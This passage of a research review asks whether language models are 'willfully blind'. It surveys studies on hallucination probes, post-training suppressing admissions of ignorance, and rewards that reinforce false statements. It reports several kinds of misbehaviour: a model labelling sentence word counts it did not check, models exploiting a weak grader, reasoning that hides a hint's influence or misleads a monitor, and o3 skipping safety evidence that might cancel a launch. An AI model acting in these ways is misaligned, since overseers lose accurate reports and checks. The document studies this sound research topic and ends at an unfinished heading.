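Repeated sampling needs no access to activations. Researchers ask the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and measure how much the meanings vary. This closely resembles the self-check suggested earlier for obscure birthdays, so its accuracy matters for the second criterion, which requires a reliable check.

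With five samples, the scatter in a model's answers predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81 in the three large models that Brzezinka found never refused. (Qwen3-14B answered only seven of its 240 questions correctly, so its figure is very uncertain.) In the Bielik study, the same method predicted errors across all the athletes with an AUROC of 0.87, but it was worse than the activations at telling famous names from invented ones. The activations seem to show whether the name is familiar, while the scatter seems to show whether the model has a stable answer.

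A version that takes less compute uses the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its own answer. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, found that the average log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86 in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained each model to say "I'm not sure" wherever this average had been low, without telling it which answers were wrong. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate on the questions it still answered fell from 45% to 16%, but it answered only 38% of all the questions.

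The method couldn't catch errors that the models made confidently, which occurred on 36% of all questions.

### Errors that look like knowledge

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for errors like these. A model may state that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, rather than Honolulu, because his name and Chicago often appear together in its training text. It may also state that "Brenda Johnston" was born in Portland when it has no information about her. Both birthplaces are false, but the first comes from something the model learned about Obama.

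Cheang and colleagues separated these errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. A large change meant the error depended on associations with the name. In LLaMA-3-8B, existing methods detected errors of the Brenda Johnston kind with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. The AUROC for the Obama kind was only 0.48 to 0.69, and the low end of that range is no better than chance.

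Some of this overlap is inevitable because the researchers sorted errors by their resemblance to real recall. But other interventions that played no part in the sorting showed the same pattern. The pattern also appeared when the researchers tried to fix the problem by training the model to decline questions that had produced errors while keeping its correct answers. The model learned to decline 82% of the Brenda Johnston kind but only 33% of the Obama kind.

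Errors of the Obama kind made up 16% of the model's mistakes overall, but close to 30% of its mistakes about the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers. People presumably ask about famous subjects more often, so the share in everyday use may be closer to 30%.

For most of these errors, the model has no internal sign that it might be wrong. It might still have found the mistake by searching the web, but a person who has no reason to doubt a belief isn't willfully blind for failing to look it up. Any experiment on avoidance should therefore exclude questions where the model has no such sign, or it will count ordinary mistakes as avoidance.

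Many questions fall between what a model clearly knows and what it clearly doesn't. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) plots the activations of Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B for questions the models got right and wrong. The two groups separated cleanly at the extremes but overlapped heavily in the middle. Some of the overlap comes from lucky guesses, which researchers record as knowledge. Training on only the quarter of questions farthest from the dividing line improved the models' overall balance between answering and abstaining. A court would have the same difficulty with a courier whose suspicion was too strong to dismiss but too weak to count as awareness of a high probability.

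Even when a model knows nothing about a subject, whether it makes up an answer depends partly on the type of fact requested. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested models on 15 types of fact about invented subjects, so any definite answer was false. For some types of fact, one simple formula converts a model's representation of a subject into its representation of the answer, and it can do this for any subject, real or not. The better such a formula fitted, the more often the models made up an answer, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 in four models. A model might therefore decline one question about an unknown person and make up the answer to another, even if both questions were rewarded in the same way.

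### Signs that a task will fail

Almost all of this evidence concerns facts. There is less evidence on long tasks, and most of it comes from asking models to report on themselves, without measuring their activations.

Those reports are too optimistic. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about succeeding, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that agents based on Google's Gemini, after finishing their work, estimated their chance of success at 77% on average, while the true rate was 22%. These results predate the current generation of agents, which succeed far more often.

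An estimate of 77% could mean that nothing in the agent's activations indicated that the work had failed, or that something did but didn't affect the estimate. Agents told to review their work by looking for bugs tended to give the best-calibrated estimates, which hints at the second explanation, since evidence of failure may have been available to an agent that looked for it. But an instruction to find faults might also lead an agent to lower all its estimates, which would improve average calibration without making the agent better at recognizing its failures.

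Barkan and colleagues have evidence that the models' optimism shows in their choices as well as their words. When failure was costly, the models chose whether to take on tasks roughly rationally, given their own estimates of their chances of success. By the betting test proposed earlier, these models look sincerely mistaken.

The closest evidence from activations comes from problems that require long reasoning rather than long projects. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tried to predict success from activations before GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, began to reason. At the model's highest reasoning setting, a linear probe reached an AUROC of only 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76, so the activations held some signal that the linear probe missed. However, the flexible probe was worse at predicting how often the model would succeed over repeated attempts. Part of the difficulty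 may be that no firm sign of failure exists before the model begins. Whether a long attempt fails can depend on what happens along the way, such as a test failing in the third hour, and a probe that reads only the beginning can't detect signs that appear later.

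## Does training remove the signal, or only the admission?

Researchers can tell from a finished model's activations that it answers despite an internal signal that it doesn't know. To learn whether training caused this, they have to compare the same model before and after post-training. Many have compared models' answers this way, but few have also compared their activations.

### Confidence rises and admissions fall

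*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recounts early evidence from OpenAI's work on GPT-4 that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and that post-training worsens their calibration even when it improves their accuracy.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) narrows down which kind of post-training harms calibration by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The pretrained version and a version also trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) were both better calibrated than the third, which was trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. According to the paper, this is because pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use a scoring rule under which a model does best by giving its true probabilities, and preference training doesn't.

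Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards, can have a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-8B was rewarded only for right answers, its average confidence on competition mathematics problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became overconfident in its wrong answers too.

An overconfident model could still admit ignorance sometimes, so researchers need to measure admissions separately. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on about 40,000 competition problems and then gave them unsolvable ones. One task was to find the number erased from a row of consecutive integers, without being told where the row began. A model with the standard training assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

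The instructions told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Even so, admissions fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of one set of unsolvable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. In nine of the twelve pairings of model and question set, the trained model declined no more than 2% of the time. (The models had not been very cautious to begin with, so some of them had little to lose.)

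*AbstentionBench* (2025), the test behind the 24% drop in abstention that Ravikumar cites, found less uniform effects in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint, or saved copy, from each stage of post-training. Post-training taught the model to abstain on some kinds of question. But on questions that left out necessary context, abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before the model had received any reward, perhaps because the example answers included few such questions. The later stage that rewarded verifiably right answers made abstention worse. So imitation, and not only reward, can make a model less likely to admit that it can't answer.

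The clearest result for binary grading comes from *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained two small models on factual questions. Both models' abstention rates fell to zero early in training and stayed there. Qwen2.5-7B had abstained on 32.5% of the questions before training. Its right answers rose from 23% to 37%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 44.5% to 63%. Llama-3.1-8B had abstained on only 6%, and its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% because it learned to answer correctly many questions that it used to get wrong.

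All of this is what one would expect if guessing is rewarded. It shows that training can suppress an admission, but not what happens to the signal that would have prompted it.

### How a right answer can teach a false fact

Training may also change what a model treats as true. Reasoning models often write false statements on the way to a right answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts the claim, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest".

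The reward depends only on that final answer. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model writes several replies to the same question, and the method compares each reply's reward with the group's average. If a reply did better than average, training makes every sentence in it more likely, including the one about Arizona, whether or not that sentence helped. This matters less in mathematics, where trying a wrong approach and backing out of it is a useful habit, but a false start about Arizona doesn't help someone who asks where Everest is.

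To measure the effect, Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on two sets of 3,609 questions. One set was trivia, and the other was about articles and short books that the models had first been given as extra training text. For each question that a model got right only some of the time, they took a reply with the right final answer and had GPT-4.1-mini find a false statement in the reasoning. They turned that statement into a multiple-choice question whose other options were also wrong, and gave the question to checkpoints from before and after the model produced the statement.

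After training, the models chose the false statement 4.83 percentage points more often, averaged over all six models and both sets. The increase was 5.66 points for the articles and books and 4.01 for the trivia, and every model showed an increase on both. For false statements that the models made about questions left out of training, the increase was only 0.17 points. Recall generally held up through a second pass over the questions, and a common penalty for drifting too far from the starting model reduced the effect by only about half a point.

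Retracting the statement made almost no difference. On the trivia questions, where the models often backtracked, retracted and unretracted statements differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. This makes sense because GRPO assigns credit to both the false statement and the retraction after it, making both more likely, but a later question can elicit the statement without the retraction.

The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, where a model most needs to notice that it doesn't know the answer. This is because of how GRPO scales rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a model writes eight replies and only one is right, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the right reply gets a weight of 0.875/0.33, or about 2.65. If seven of the eight are right, each right reply gets a weight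 of only 0.125/0.33, or about 0.38. A false statement in the one lucky reply to a hard question therefore gets seven times as much reinforcement as one in a right reply to an easy question.

Atmakuru and Goyal also replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above", which was then the correct choice. The models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after training that rewarded the false statement. The largest drop, from 41.6% to 24%, was for Qwen3-30B-A3B on the articles and books. The rate did not change consistently for statements about the questions left out of training.

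These average effects are modest. A rise of 4.83 points means that a model picks about five more of every hundred false statements than before. Choosing a statement from a list is also easier than volunteering it, and rejecting three false statements is not quite the same as saying "I don't know". Atmakuru and Goyal partly address the gap between choosing and volunteering by showing that the probability of a model generating the statement itself also jumped straight after the relevant update. A tighter comparison would use false statements from replies that training had penalized, because with the held-out questions, training neither rewarded the statements nor included the questions.

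Still, the mechanism matters for willful blindness because it doesn't require the model to avoid anything. If the false statement now looks familiar to the model, a check that relies on the model's memory may confirm it. Such a model would be blinded, in the sense used earlier, rather than willfully blind.

### Is the signal still there?

A model that stops admitting ignorance could be willfully blind if its inability signal remains after training, but it is sincerely wrong if the signal has faded. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure both the signal and the admissions at several checkpoints. Few studies do this, and the closest ones each omit something important.

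Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closest to answering this question in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of factual questions, after which it declined unanswerable questions much less often. Probes trained on the fine-tuned model's activations still separated answerable from unanswerable questions well at every layer. Probes trained on the original model also worked on the fine-tuned one without adjustment. This second finding is better evidence that the original signal survived, because new probes could have picked up a different pattern. Shi, Wang and colleagues conclude that the model could still recognize what it didn't know but had lost the ability to express it.

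That is the result one would want for a model trained by reward, but their model learned by imitation. Their unanswerable questions also rested on false premises. A probe might recognize such a question from its content, without detecting anything about what the model knows.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning. They took arithmetic problems the model had solved, planted a mistake in an early step (such as adding 3 to one of the numbers), and let the model continue. A probe read the activations at a later step that depended on the mistake. Its AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, while the model's accuracy on first attempts rose from 58% to 61.3%. The same method could detect changes between checkpoints, since it distinguished early from late ones at the final answer with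 a score of 0.93.

This suggests that training changed the model's answers but not its internal response to mistakes. But Bangera and Gupta didn't measure admissions, and accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, so there may not have been much change to detect. Their first checkpoint also came after 200 steps of training, and Gao and colleagues saw abstention disappear early, so a signal could in principle fade before the first checkpoint.

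*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions. The direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones was very similar in both. The direction linked to refusing harmful requests had changed, and the pretrained version of it had little effect in the post-trained model. This fits the idea that post-training changes how a model responds more than what it represents. However, judging whether "Seattle is in France" is true differs from judging whether one can answer a question, and refusing to help with a crime differs from admitting ignorance.

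Two other studies looked only at finished models, but they show how large the gap between signal and report can be. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked two reasoning models for their confidence in factual answers and trained a probe to estimate it from activations just before the answer. On one set of questions about named people and things, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence was off by 53 percentage points on average, while the probe's estimate was off by 1.4. Some of that advantage comes from the probe's training, which used thousands of answers already marked right or wrong. Stated confidence came much closer to the probe at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.91. The model's reports therefore still carried a lot of the information, even though the confidence they stated was far too high.

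Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five reasoning models mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information. By the end of the reasoning, probes could distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems more than 80% of the time in most of the models. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts where the model had repeated itself until it reached the length limit, it would have correctly answered "I don't know" if interrupted at some earlier point.

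Most of this evidence suggests that the signal survives training. The main exception is Yin and colleagues' finding that training damaged signals of tool reliability. Atmakuru and Goyal's result is compatible with both survival and damage. A model may keep a good general sense of which questions it can't answer while losing its doubts about particular falsehoods that training happened to reward.

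### Teaching models to admit it again

If training can suppress admissions, it can presumably restore them. Shi, Zhao and Song replaced 10% of their training problems with unsolvable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B then declined 81% of the unsolvable word problems instead of 1%. It also declined 94% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are, although it had trained only on mathematics. Its accuracy on solvable problems fell by 0 to 8 points, depending on the test. A smaller model barely learned to decline when 10% of the problems were unsolvable, and needed 30%.

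The model's generalization from mathematics to questions about aliens is impressive if it had learned to recognize its limits. But all the solvable problems in the evaluation were mathematical. A model that had learned to decline every factual question would also have done very well on the unanswerable ones.

That worry is realistic, because rewards for abstention can easily produce too much of it. Jha and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer to a multiple-choice medical question and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know". With a reward of −0.5, Granite-3.3-2B never abstained. At 0 it abstained on 78% of the questions, and at 0.3 on all of them. Qwen-3-4B was less sensitive. At 0.3 its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48%. (The tests had only about a hundred questions, so the exact figures are rough.)

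According to Gao and colleagues, this happens because early in training, a model's attempts at a hard question often include wrong answers and admissions but no right answers. The admissions then score above average every time, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to answer. In some runs it came to abstain on everything, and training stalled because every reply earned the same reward.

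Their method, KARL, bases the reward on the model's whole group of attempts at a question. If at least one attempt is right, right answers earn 1, and wrong answers and admissions lose 1. If none is right, admissions earn 1. For the first half of training, KARL also uses binary grading on half the questions so that the model keeps trying to answer. The table compares KARL with binary grading and with the fixed reward from *TruthRL* (2025), which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an admission and −1 for a wrong answer. All figures are percentages of the questions.

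| Training | Llama: right | Llama: abstains | Llama: wrong | Qwen: right | Qwen: abstains | Qwen: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| Binary grading | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| Fixed reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

Gao and colleagues stress that KARL reduces errors and raises accuracy compared with the untrained model. But its accuracy is lower than with binary grading, by 13.6 points in Llama and 10.7 in Qwen. Whether it beats the fixed reward depends on how harmful errors are. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, the very cautious Qwen model still scores higher, with a net 6.8 points per hundred questions to KARL's 2.1.

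Supervised fine-tuning can also teach admissions, by showing a model examples that match what it does and doesn't know. An older method, R-Tuning, sorts the training questions into known and unknown and adds an expression of uncertainty to the answers for the unknown ones. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) refines this by asking the model each question five times. Questions the model gets right more often receive more weight in training. If it never gets a question right, the training answer ends with a marker for "I don't know". With R-Tuning, half of the model's correct answers on a general test carried a needless "I don't know". The newer method cut this share to 11% on the general test and from 44% to 4% on science questions. The newer method's accuracy was at most two points below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

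*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards the content of an admission as well as the admission itself. When a problem is unsolvable, the model gets 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly naming what is missing. It loses a point for saying "I don't know" to a solvable problem. This scheme comes closer than the others to rewarding a self-check, because a model can't reliably name the missing information without examining the problem.

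### What would a quick recovery mean?

Some of these repairs work fast. Shi, Wang and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model's honesty score rebounded after 60 updates. In experiments by Shi, Zhao and Song, two models learned most of their new caution within 50 steps. Such a quick recovery suggests that the model only had to reconnect an existing signal to its answers, since rebuilding a destroyed signal would presumably take much longer.

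The inference is weaker than it looks, because a model can also learn quickly to refuse more of everything. In Shi, Wang and colleagues' experiments, retraining raised the model's score for identifying unanswerable questions from 56.5 to 68.6 on one test. But a model that refused every question would score about 67 on a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The gap between how often the model refused unanswerable and answerable questions narrowed slightly, from 23.3 to 20.9 points. A more targeted repair, which reset selected parts of the network to their earlier values, widened this gap on four tests out of five. That is better evidence that the model can tell the two kinds of question apart, although the reset might restore a damaged signal as well as its connection to the answer.

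*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that when the answer option "Unknown" was replaced with a random word such as "Triangular", models chose the random word nearly as often. They were apparently responding to the extra option, and only partly to doubt.

A failure to recover also doesn't show whether training removed the signal. When Gao and colleagues used only binary grading in the first stage of training, abstention never came back in the second, even though the second stage rewarded it. As in the open-ended mathematics experiment by Jha and colleagues, there were no admissions to reward, so this could have happened even if the model's signal was intact.

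Repairs that leave the model's weights unchanged avoid part of this problem, because the model can't learn anything new from them. Liu and colleagues monitored a model's activations as it reasoned and nudged it toward abstaining when the activations indicated that a problem was unsolvable. One model's abstention rate on unsolvable problems rose from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on solvable ones fell by only about one point. A blanket increase in refusals would have lowered that accuracy far more, so the activations must have held usable information that wasn't reaching the answer. A convincing test for reward training would apply the same intervention at checkpoints from before, during and after the fall in admissions.

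### Rewarding the admission separately

With all the repairs so far, a model that says "I don't know" gives up its chance at a right answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this tradeoff. A version of GPT-5 Thinking first answered, then wrote a separate confession listing the instructions it should have followed, whether it had followed each one, and where it was unsure. A separate reward scored the confession only for honesty and did not affect the reward for the answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting a shortcut.

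In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard, then labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" whether or not the numbers were right. In its confession, it reported that it had failed to meet the requirement. Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. (The share of violations that it didn't confess would be higher, unless it broke an instruction every time.)

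OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, yet its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI argues that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing an account that would satisfy the grader. This is the best evidence here that training can push a model's answers and admissions in opposite directions. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward simply erases a model's awareness of its failures.

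But a confession comes after the answer, and the model may first discover its mistake when it counts its words again. An accurate confession therefore doesn't show that the model had a signal of its inability before it answered. In the letter example, the written reasoning is evidence of an earlier signal because the model expresses doubt there before answering. OpenAI reports that confessions remain effective when the model answers without written reasoning, but those cases lack this evidence.

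OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept that reveals bad behavior without preventing it. It found that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realized it had made a mistake. Some of those cases are presumably innocent, but a model would also have nothing to confess if it had skipped the check that would have revealed its mistake. A reward for honesty alone gives it no reason to run that check.

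## Do models avoid unwelcome evidence when they reason and act?

A model can run a check and still be blind to the result if its reasoning explains it away. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) tested whether rewards can make a model reason this way. They call it motivated reasoning, a term they take from Ziva Kunda, the psychologist who ran the caffeine experiment. It means reasoning toward a conclusion one already favors by emphasizing the evidence for it and playing down the evidence against it.

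Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, in five separate settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, such as requests for instructions on robbing a bank. In the other four, the model gave advice about simple choices. They trained one model to recommend a safe option over a risky one, and another to recommend the risky option. They trained a third to recommend an immediate payoff over a larger delayed one, and a fourth to recommend the delayed payoff. In each of ten training rounds, the model wrote 16 replies to every prompt, and the method reinforced the highest-scoring reply and discouraged the lowest.

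They then tested the models on new prompts and added a "constitution", a list of principles that contradicted what training had rewarded. For example, a model trained to recommend the immediate payoff was told to favor the delayed one, and had to work through the principles before giving its final answer.

In all five settings, the models followed the constitution less as training went on, and their reasoning became more strained. One model argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism. The models' reasoning favored whatever training had rewarded, regardless of the constitution's principles. The model trained toward safe options found reasons to set aside a constitution that favored risk, and the model trained toward risky options did the same to a constitution that favored safety.

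To measure this, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the two authors then scored 50 examples from one setting by hand. The scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point of each other in 46, which is good agreement for such a vague quality. A bigger worry is that Gemini was shown the conclusion of the reasoning, and may have rated reasoning as motivated simply because it disobeyed the constitution. Genuine reasoning declined at about the same pace as obedience, so it's hard to say how much the scores add to what the obedience rate already shows.

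The prompt also made rationalization more likely. In the four advice settings, it asked the model for its view of the right answer before the model went through the principles, which invites a defense of that answer. When Howe and Carroll removed this step, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly. The reasoning could also mislead a small monitoring model, which approved some violations that it had caught when it saw only the answer.

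This is close to the test suggested earlier for Talbott's view of self-deception, in which researchers force a model to run a check and see whether it misreads the result. The models did misread it, sometimes with inventive excuses. But language models can write a plausible argument for almost anything, so such excuses are weaker evidence of resourceful self-deception in a model than in a person.

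Of the five criteria for willful blindness, this experiment most clearly meets the fifth, because the pattern grew with training. It also meets the third, since the models went through the principles and then gave answers that ignored them. The reversal between safe and risky options is fairly good evidence for the fourth. Working through the principles was an available check, as the second requires, though not an especially reliable one. The experiment does not meet the first criterion, because the conflict was between a reward and an instruction, and the models were able to do what the constitution asked.

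The constitution appeared only in the tests, so training never rewarded a model for misreading one. Training rewarded a conclusion, and distorted reasoning developed as a side effect. Binary grading could have a similar effect. A model that has learned always to produce an answer might find reasons to ignore a missing premise. The model that assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37 may have done this, but Shi, Zhao and Song counted its admissions and did not score its reasoning.

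### Is the answer settled before the reasoning begins?

If a model's answer is already fixed when it starts writing its reasoning, a self-check in that reasoning has no effect on the answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for signs of this in three open models: Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B.

Mirtaheri and Belkin gave each model multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint toward each option in turn. Some hints said that an expert favored the option, some made it look as though the model had already chosen it, and some marked it as correct in a tag attached to the question. If the model switched to the hinted option, they labeled its reasoning "motivated". Models rarely switched to any other option, so the hints changed the answers and the switches were not just random. The researchers then discarded the replies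 whose reasoning mentioned the hint. In the remaining motivated replies, the hint had changed the answer, but the reasoning presented the answer as the model's own work.

Probes trained on the activations could predict these cases before the model wrote anything. Their AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 across models, question sets and types of hint. These early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model given the complete reasoning, at separating answers that depended on the hint from answers that merely agreed with it. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

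Mirtaheri and Belkin also tracked the hint through the reasoning. In one example, a probe on Qwen's activations was 99% accurate at the start in identifying which option the hint favored. Its accuracy fell to near the 25% expected by chance in the middle of the reasoning, then rose to 95% by the end. The model seems to have set the hint aside while it reasoned and returned to it when it answered.

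This is consistent with the model committing to the hinted option early and then writing a justification. But a model that is unsure of the answer is presumably easier to sway, so the early probes may partly be detecting doubt about the question. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features cause the behavior. Following an expert's hint isn't unreasonable in itself, but leaving the hint out of the written reasoning is a fault.

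The experiment is mainly relevant to the third criterion, because it suggests that a model's written examination of a question can have little influence on its answer. It doesn't establish the other criteria. A hint is not a limitation of the model, nobody varied the negative consequences of an answer, and the models had all finished training before the experiment began.

### Choosing not to look

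A model can distort the evidence it already has when it reasons, and if it can act in the world, it can also decline to collect evidence. People do this even when the evidence is free.

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang showed in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007) that people often avoid facts that would make a selfish choice harder to justify. They used variants of the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money she and a stranger receive. In one variant, she did not know whether the option that paid her more would leave the stranger worse off, but she could find out at no cost before choosing. Many participants chose not to find out and took the larger sum. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) describes them as using uncertainty as an excuse for selfish choices while still appearing fair. Because finding out was free, a wish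 to save effort can't easily explain their ignorance.

Tafveez built a benchmark called SAFE to see whether AI models do something similar. In each scenario, the model plays a professional who has to decide whether to launch an AI system, for example a clinical director about to introduce an assistant for emergency triage. The model can launch immediately or first look at evidence about the system's safety. If it looks, it then decides whether to halt the launch, go ahead, or go ahead with a partial fix. A successful launch earns 100 points, a launch that later fails loses 150, and a halted launch earns nothing.

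There are 900 scenarios, covering every combination of five professional fields and four other factors:

- The chance that looking will reveal a problem is 10%, 40% or 70%.
- The kind of problem to expect ranges over four levels, from a mislabeled setting that affects nobody to a system with a much higher error rate for a protected group of people.
- Looking costs 0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or else carries a warning that merely asking for the evidence may trigger a review that cancels the project.
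- The evidence is a report that is ready to read, a report that may or may not exist in the records, or a mass of background material.

Tafveez ran four models through each scenario five times. When a report was ready to read, Claude Opus 4.8 looked at it in 96% of the runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, in 48%.

The severity of the possible problem had the largest effect on whether the models checked for it. o3 checked in 15% of the runs when the problem would be negligible and in 89% when it would be serious. When the models found a medium or serious problem, they almost always halted the launch and gave up the 100 points. They therefore checked most often when a finding was most likely to stop the launch, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a model that avoids bad news.

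The stated chance of a problem mattered much less. Raising it from 10% to 70% increased how often the models looked by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 21 for Sonnet and 13 for o3. Even at 70%, o3 looked in only 53% of the runs. A courier who knew that 70% of such suitcases held drugs would probably meet the law's requirement of a high probability. But unlike the suitcases, many of the reports that o3 left unopened could have revealed only something trivial.

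### Effort or unwelcome news?

Penalizing models for looking had a large effect. Tafveez isolated this effect in a second experiment with 50 scenarios, using only the background material. Looking carried either no penalty or a 60-point penalty. Some prompts also said that, before launch, the model would have to deal with any problem it found, and some of these added that this might delay or cancel the project. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model looked under three of the six combinations of penalty and prompt wording.

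| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, with no duty to act | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 points, with no duty to act | 33 | 18 | 72 | 32 |
| Free, with a duty to act and possible delay or cancellation | 100 | 40 | 100 | 90 |

The second row shows a collapse in three of the four models, but much of it may be sensible. Suppose, for simplicity, that every problem makes the launch fail unless the model halts it. Looking then saves 150 points whenever there is a problem, so on average it is worth 15 points if the chance of a problem is 10%, 60 points if it is 40%, and 105 points if it is 70%. Spending 60 points to look loses points on average in the first case, breaks even in the second, and gains points only in the third. Many of the problems would be too minor to make a launch fail, which makes looking worth even less. A model that declines to look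 is therefore saving points, so its choice fails the fourth criterion for the same reason that skipping a slow check does.

The third row is a better test of avoidance because it differs from the first only in what happens if the model finds something. Looking itself carries no penalty in either row. GPT-5.5 and Opus still looked every time in the third row. Sonnet looked slightly less often than in the first row, and o3's rate dropped from 100% to 40%.

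Tafveez then kept the duty to fix problems but removed the mention of delay or cancellation. Sonnet's rate recovered to 96% and o3's to 86%. Tafveez concludes that the models were deterred mainly by the threat to the points, rather than by the duty that comes with knowing. In Tafveez's view, this weakens the case for strategic ignorance (staying ignorant because knowledge would be inconvenient).

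That conclusion is well supported for three of the models. For GPT-5.5 and Opus, mentioning a duty even seemed to encourage looking when looking was expensive. GPT-5.5's rate of looking rose from 33% to 55% when the prompt mentioned a duty with possible delay or cancellation, and to 47% when it mentioned the duty alone. Opus's rate rose from 72% to 96% and 92%, respectively. An agent avoiding obligations would have looked less often. Tafveez suggests that mentioning a duty may make looking seem like a required procedure instead of an optional one, though the experiment can't confirm this.

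The conclusion for o3 depends on what strategic ignorance means. If it means avoiding a duty, o3 shows only a little of it, a drop of 14 points. But the fourth criterion is whether a model checks less when the result would reduce its reward, and a finding that may cancel a project worth 100 points is such a result. The courier who leaves the suitcase closed may likewise not mind having to report drugs, and simply not want to lose his fee. By this standard, o3's drop from 100% to 40% is the clearest case of avoidance in the benchmark. A fixed habit of not looking can't explain this drop, because it depends on consequences that o3 could learn only from the prompt.

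In a further test with a similar result, Tafveez reran 25 cases in which o3 had declined to look while under a duty, this time without the duty. o3 looked in 64% of them. Sonnet looked in 8% of its 25 cases and GPT-5.5 in none of its 23. Opus had never declined under a duty, so it had no cases to test. Because the cases were chosen as ones where the duty might have mattered, the test shows that a duty can determine whether o3 looks, but not how often it does so.

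The o3 results warrant caution. Tafveez picked some of the 50 scenarios because models had tended not to look at the evidence in them. In the main benchmark, o3 looked more often when warned that merely asking for the evidence might get the project canceled than when given numerical penalties, although the warning should have made it look less often if it was protecting its points. Its avoidance therefore seems to depend heavily on wording.

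The SAFE benchmark partly meets the first criterion at best, because the prompt tells the model that there may be a problem, and the problem is in somebody else's product. It meets the second and third because a check is available and the model can skip it. Only o3 clearly meets the fourth, though Sonnet shows a slight sign of it. The benchmark doesn't address the fifth, because it includes no versions of these models from before post-training, and the points exist only in the prompt.

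### What the models said, and what they did after looking

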